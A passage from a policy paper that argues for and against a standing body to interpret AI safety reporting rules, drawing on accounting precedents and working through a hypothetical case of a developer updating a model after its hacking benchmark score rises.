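A standing group could answer the open questions that depend on wording. The argument for creating one is that developers keep facing the same questions about what they must report, that readers cannot compare the reports when each developer answers for itself, and that rewriting the shared rules takes too long to answer the questions in time.

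Several proposals come close to such a body. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, would have independent experts advise governments on what developers should report. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) suggests a repository of recommended testing practices that could change faster than the higher-level EU standards. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposes a standards body that would update its tests regularly, perhaps every quarter. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, list 15 kinds of participant in a system for checking AI. One is an arbitration authority, but it would settle disputes between a company and its evaluator, not publish interpretations of the rules for everyone. NTIA's list of features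 to borrow from financial reporting also lacks an interpretive body. The argument, safeguards and worked example below are therefore extrapolated from the accounting cases, not taken from these sources.

### Testing the premises

The best evidence that questions recur comes from *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), which compared nine companies that sell access to their models. Each company has to decide how precisely its safety report identifies the version it tested. Only Anthropic named an exact version that customers could use, but some of its figures came from other internal versions. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 used general product names, although OpenAI also offered dated versions. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. One author did all the scoring from public documents, so individual scores may be debatable, but the pattern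 is clear.

Rulings on thresholds would be less useful across developers, because each developer writes its own thresholds. A ruling on when OpenAI's extra safeguards apply would not help Anthropic interpret its factor of two. But such questions do recur at the same developer. In July, five months after the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, Fortune (2026) reported new doubts about whether OpenAI had complied with the same safeguard.

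Different answers make reports hard to compare. Eight of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's sample publish release notes, but only two flag changes that affect safety. When the notes mention no such change, a reader cannot tell whether nothing changed or the company thought the change too small to report. Outside tests could help, but six of the nine companies' terms of service restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so.

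Still, comparison matters less in AI safety reporting than in accounting. An investor choosing between two airlines needs their profits measured the same way, while a hospital worried about one model mainly needs an accurate report on that model. Common answers to questions of interpretation would be more useful to auditors, who will check several developers against the same law. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

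Shared rules do take longer to rewrite than leading developers take to release new models. Kalkar and colleagues estimate that a leading developer releases a model every two months or so on average. The EU's Code of Practice took about nine months to write, so a rewrite at that pace would span four or five releases. Hassabis's quarterly updates would not solve this problem, because they cover tests and benchmarks, not the wording of reporting duties.

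Developers' own frameworks, by contrast, are easy to change. *Silent Revision* (2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks and found that outsiders generally had trouble following the revisions. California requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and the reasons for the change within 30 days. A developer that can rewrite its own rules has little need for a committee to interpret them, but outsiders may have more need of one, to establish what the old wording required.

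### Objections and replies

An interpretive body needs a standard to interpret, and much of the American standard does not exist. In June, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) was still inviting people to join new standards work. In August, the advocacy group ARI (2026) counted three states with laws on safety frameworks, while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for a federal law. Tim O'Reilly's AI Disclosures Project began with the hope of "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles", modelled on GAAP. The foreword to *One Year Later* (O'Reilly, 2025) said the project "didn't get very far initially" because it was difficult to find a standard language.

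This objection seems decisive for the White House accord, because a body that defined "critical areas" or "independent" would be writing the standard, as the EITF in effect did with its 3% test. The objection is much weaker in Europe, where the Code specifies in some detail what a report must contain and when a developer must update it.

Another objection is that the people who understand these models mostly work for the companies that build them. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of evaluators that overlaps heavily with developers' staff, and cite a warning that shared networks and beliefs could produce a "monoculture". The EITF worked even though 11 of its original 15 members were audit partners, but each audit firm had many clients with different interests, and the SEC's chief accountant could block an answer. A developer's employees, by contrast, work for a single company and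 often own shares in it.

Kalkar and colleagues would bar anyone who owns shares in a company, or whose close family does, from evaluating it. An interpretation affects every developer, so the same principle would bar most employees of developers from voting on interpretations. They could still submit questions and explain at public meetings how their systems work. The voting members would know less about unreleased models, which is a real loss, but most questions of wording do not depend on trade secrets.

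Quick answers can also become targets. Abraham and Bucknall concede that their proposed numerical triggers carry this risk, since a company could tune its model to the reference tests while the model's behaviour changed elsewhere. They suggest rotating the tests or keeping some private. An interpretive body could avoid the problem more simply by issuing no numbers of its own. Its answers would then be vaguer, and companies would press for a figure, as auditors' clients did with special-purpose entities.

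The hardest objection to answer is that many disputes are scientific. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI has no definitive way to measure whether a model can work independently for long periods, so it relies on proxy tests. Interpreting the framework could not improve those tests. Nguyen and colleagues think there is no settled science of frontier assessment. An interpretive body would have to refuse such questions, which might be most of those it received.

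An interpretive body could still have handled part of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. The Midas Project argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model, but OpenAI had no outside body to ask.

### Six safeguards

An AI interpretive body could screen questions before taking them up. The EITF worked on bundled sales for more than a year before the SEC's chief accountant told FASB that the problem had become too big for the task force. The IFRS Interpretations Committee's four tests are meant to catch such questions earlier. Staff at an AI body could check in a few days whether several developers face the question, whether it concerns wording, and whether the existing text gives an adequate basis for an answer.

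**A ban on new principles.** The IFRS Foundation forbids its boards to introduce or change a principle in a package of minor improvements. The EITF's answer on the September 11 attacks came close to creating an exception to the rule it was interpreting, which shows why an interpretive body needs a similar ban. The ban causes no delay when the existing text is good enough to answer the question. Otherwise the question must wait for the standard-setter, and a flawed standard may force the body to give a bad answer, as happened with emission rights.

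The parent body could either ratify each interpretation or have only a right to object. The EITF's 1990 answer on leases, which grew into the 3% test, needed no board vote. When FASB voted on a consensus in 2003, it took 13 days. A right of objection can be quicker because the parent body has to act only if it disagrees, but then nobody can tell whether its silence means approval or inattention.

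**A short public comment period.** In September 2001 the EITF discovered in the eight days between meetings that its draft would not work for airlines. Accounting bodies now take far longer. The IFRS committee normally allows 60 days for comments on an agenda decision. WICPA reported on 7 September 2026 that FASB would take comments on a set of technical corrections until 19 November, a period of at least 73 days.

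The body could give each answer an expiry date. None of the accounting answers in the earlier cases lapsed automatically. The lease answer might have done less damage if the EITF had needed to renew it every year, since each renewal would have reminded FASB that the standard was missing. An expiry date would not delay the first answer, but members would later have to review old answers instead of new questions, and developers could lose a useful answer if the body missed a date.

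Whoever next revises the base standard should have to write each interpretation into the text or cancel it. FASB's Codification is a precedent for writing interpretations into the text. Accountants still argue over the authority of the Transition Resource Group's memos, which were not subject to such a rule. The rule would make each revision take slightly longer, but it would not delay the original interpretations.

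### One question from submission to expiry

A hypothetical developer, Larch, has signed the EU's Code. In January it releases a model that solves 40 of 200 difficult hacking tasks, or 20%. Larch's framework treats 30% as the threshold for a new cyber assessment. In its report to the AI Office, Larch argues that the risk is acceptable both because the score is below the threshold and because filters block most attempts at misuse.

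In March, Larch releases an updated model under the same name. After further training, the model solves 72 of the tasks, or 36%. Larch argues that the old report still covers the update because it is the same model with the same filters. Another developer, Rowan, is planning a similar update and asks the interpretive body, without naming Larch, whether that argument is right. The timetable is invented too.

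| Day | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rowan submits the question | Staff publish it |
| 5 | Gate | Accepted: three developers have similar thresholds, nobody disputes the score, and the Code covers changes in capability |
| 12 | Draft answer | The old report is not enough |
| 26 | Comments close | Two developers ask about small increases |
| 33 | Final vote | The members approve a clarified text |
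| 40 | The AI Office's week to object ends | The answer takes effect |
| 405 | Expiry | The answer lapses unless the body renews it |

The draft relies on the wording of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), under which a developer must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined". One of the Code's examples is a material change in capabilities through further training. Larch's justification had two parts, and one of them is no longer true. The filters may still be enough by themselves, but Larch has to make that argument in an updated report.

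The Code requires the new report, and the full risk assessment behind it, to come before the release. The members cannot exempt small updates from this rule, because that would amend the Code, but they can explain how to reuse old work. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that an update requires re-examining only the evidence it affects, so Larch could keep its task definitions and scoring methods but would need new results for the new version.

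The two developers who comment note that on 200 tasks, a rise from 29% to 31% could easily be chance. Under the final text, a measured score above the threshold still gives a developer "reasonable grounds", and the developer should explain any statistical doubt in the updated report. Larch set the 30% threshold itself, so the final text does not give the industry a new target.

Rowan now completes its report before releasing its update. A third developer, Hazel, has already released an update based on Larch's reading, so it has to complete its report afterward. The IFRS committee's decision on cloud software left companies unsure how long they had to comply, so the AI Office should set a deadline when it clears the answer. As a precedent, the Code allows a developer acting in good faith to deliver a report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version.

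Forty days is shorter than the comment period alone for an agenda decision. At METR's estimate of the current trend, the length of tasks AI models can complete would grow by a factor of about 1.3 in those 40 days. But people can use Larch's more capable model that whole time without an updated report. The answer helps Rowan's customers more than Larch's, and the AI Office would have to take any urgent action against Larch.

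If the Commission arranges a revision of the Code during the following year, the drafters must add the answer to the Code or cancel it. If there is no revision, the body must vote again before day 405. Larch's duty to update its report comes from the Code and continues even if the interpretation lapses.

### A question the body must refuse

In a variant of this case, the update raises Larch's score only to 28%, but an outside evaluator argues that the 30% threshold is too lenient because attackers need less help than they used to. The evaluator asks the body to declare that every developer should use 25% instead.

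The body should refuse by day 5. The Code gives no such percentage, so nobody could derive 25% by interpreting it, and choosing the right level is partly a scientific problem. If the body answered anyway, it would give developers a threshold like accounting's 3% test, and some would soon train models that scored just under 25%. The body should publish its refusal and send the evaluator's evidence to the AI Office, which can encourage a revision of the Code.

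Despite the refusal, Larch might have to revise its report. The Code also requires an update when new developments suggest that the original risk assessment was materially inaccurate, and the evaluator's evidence might meet that condition even at 28%. The body could explain this without choosing a threshold.

A revision could take many months, and the AI Office might ignore the referral, so the office should have to state within 30 days whether it will act and why. The SEC expects something similar of FASB when SEC staff refer a question to it.

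### Guidance from the regulator alone

A simpler arrangement would leave interpretation to regulators. The AI Office could answer Rowan's question on its website without a gate, a vote or a comment period, perhaps within two weeks. Rowan would also care more about the AI Office's interpretation than a committee's, because the office can fine it. For a question this close to the text of the Code, regulator guidance is probably the better choice in Europe.

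The European Commission's longer answers have taken months, and no outside body can check them before they take effect. An interpretive body would add that check, but the process would take a few more weeks.

In the United States, whether AI safety reporting needs an interpretive body depends on institutions that do not exist yet. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a federal agency with the power, from the start, to block a model's release, while Hassabis prefers his industry-funded standards body. Amodei's agency could interpret its own rules, so a separate interpretive body would mainly give advice. The need for a separate body would be greater under Hassabis's proposal, because companies would fund the organisation that set their requirements.

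### A standard that requires updates

The base standard could instead require a new report whenever a model's hazards change. The Code already does much of this, because besides the duty to update, it requires developers to list in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would fail. If Larch had listed "a score above 30%", it would have had no argument in March, and nobody would have needed to wait 40 days. Developers can sometimes foresee such crossings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* report rated that model below High for cyber risk but predicted that models would cross the threshold soon.

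This is the best of the three approaches for the worked question, because Larch would have to report before releasing the update. But the drafters still have to describe a change in hazard, which the Code does with the word "materially". Abraham and Bucknall would replace such words with three triggers. A large enough change in capability would require a full new evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documents, and a change to a component such as a filter would go into a public log. Larch's jump from 20% to 36% would probably count as a change in capability, but Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations.

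Detailed duties also need exceptions, and people will ask about those. The Code requires a new report at least every six months on a developer's most capable models, unless the developer will release a more capable one in less than a month. It does not specify what happens if the launch slips. It also exempts models from the six-month update if they are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice* explained that the wider concept of similarly safe models is meant for cases such as a developer releasing small and large models together. Larch might try to use it for an update, though a higher hacking score would make that difficult.

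A well-written standard would therefore leave an interpretive body with fewer and smaller questions, which it can answer safely. California's law has no list of examples like the Code's, so a body asked what "substantially modified" means would have little more than the phrase itself to work from. The EITF was in much the same position with leases in 1990.
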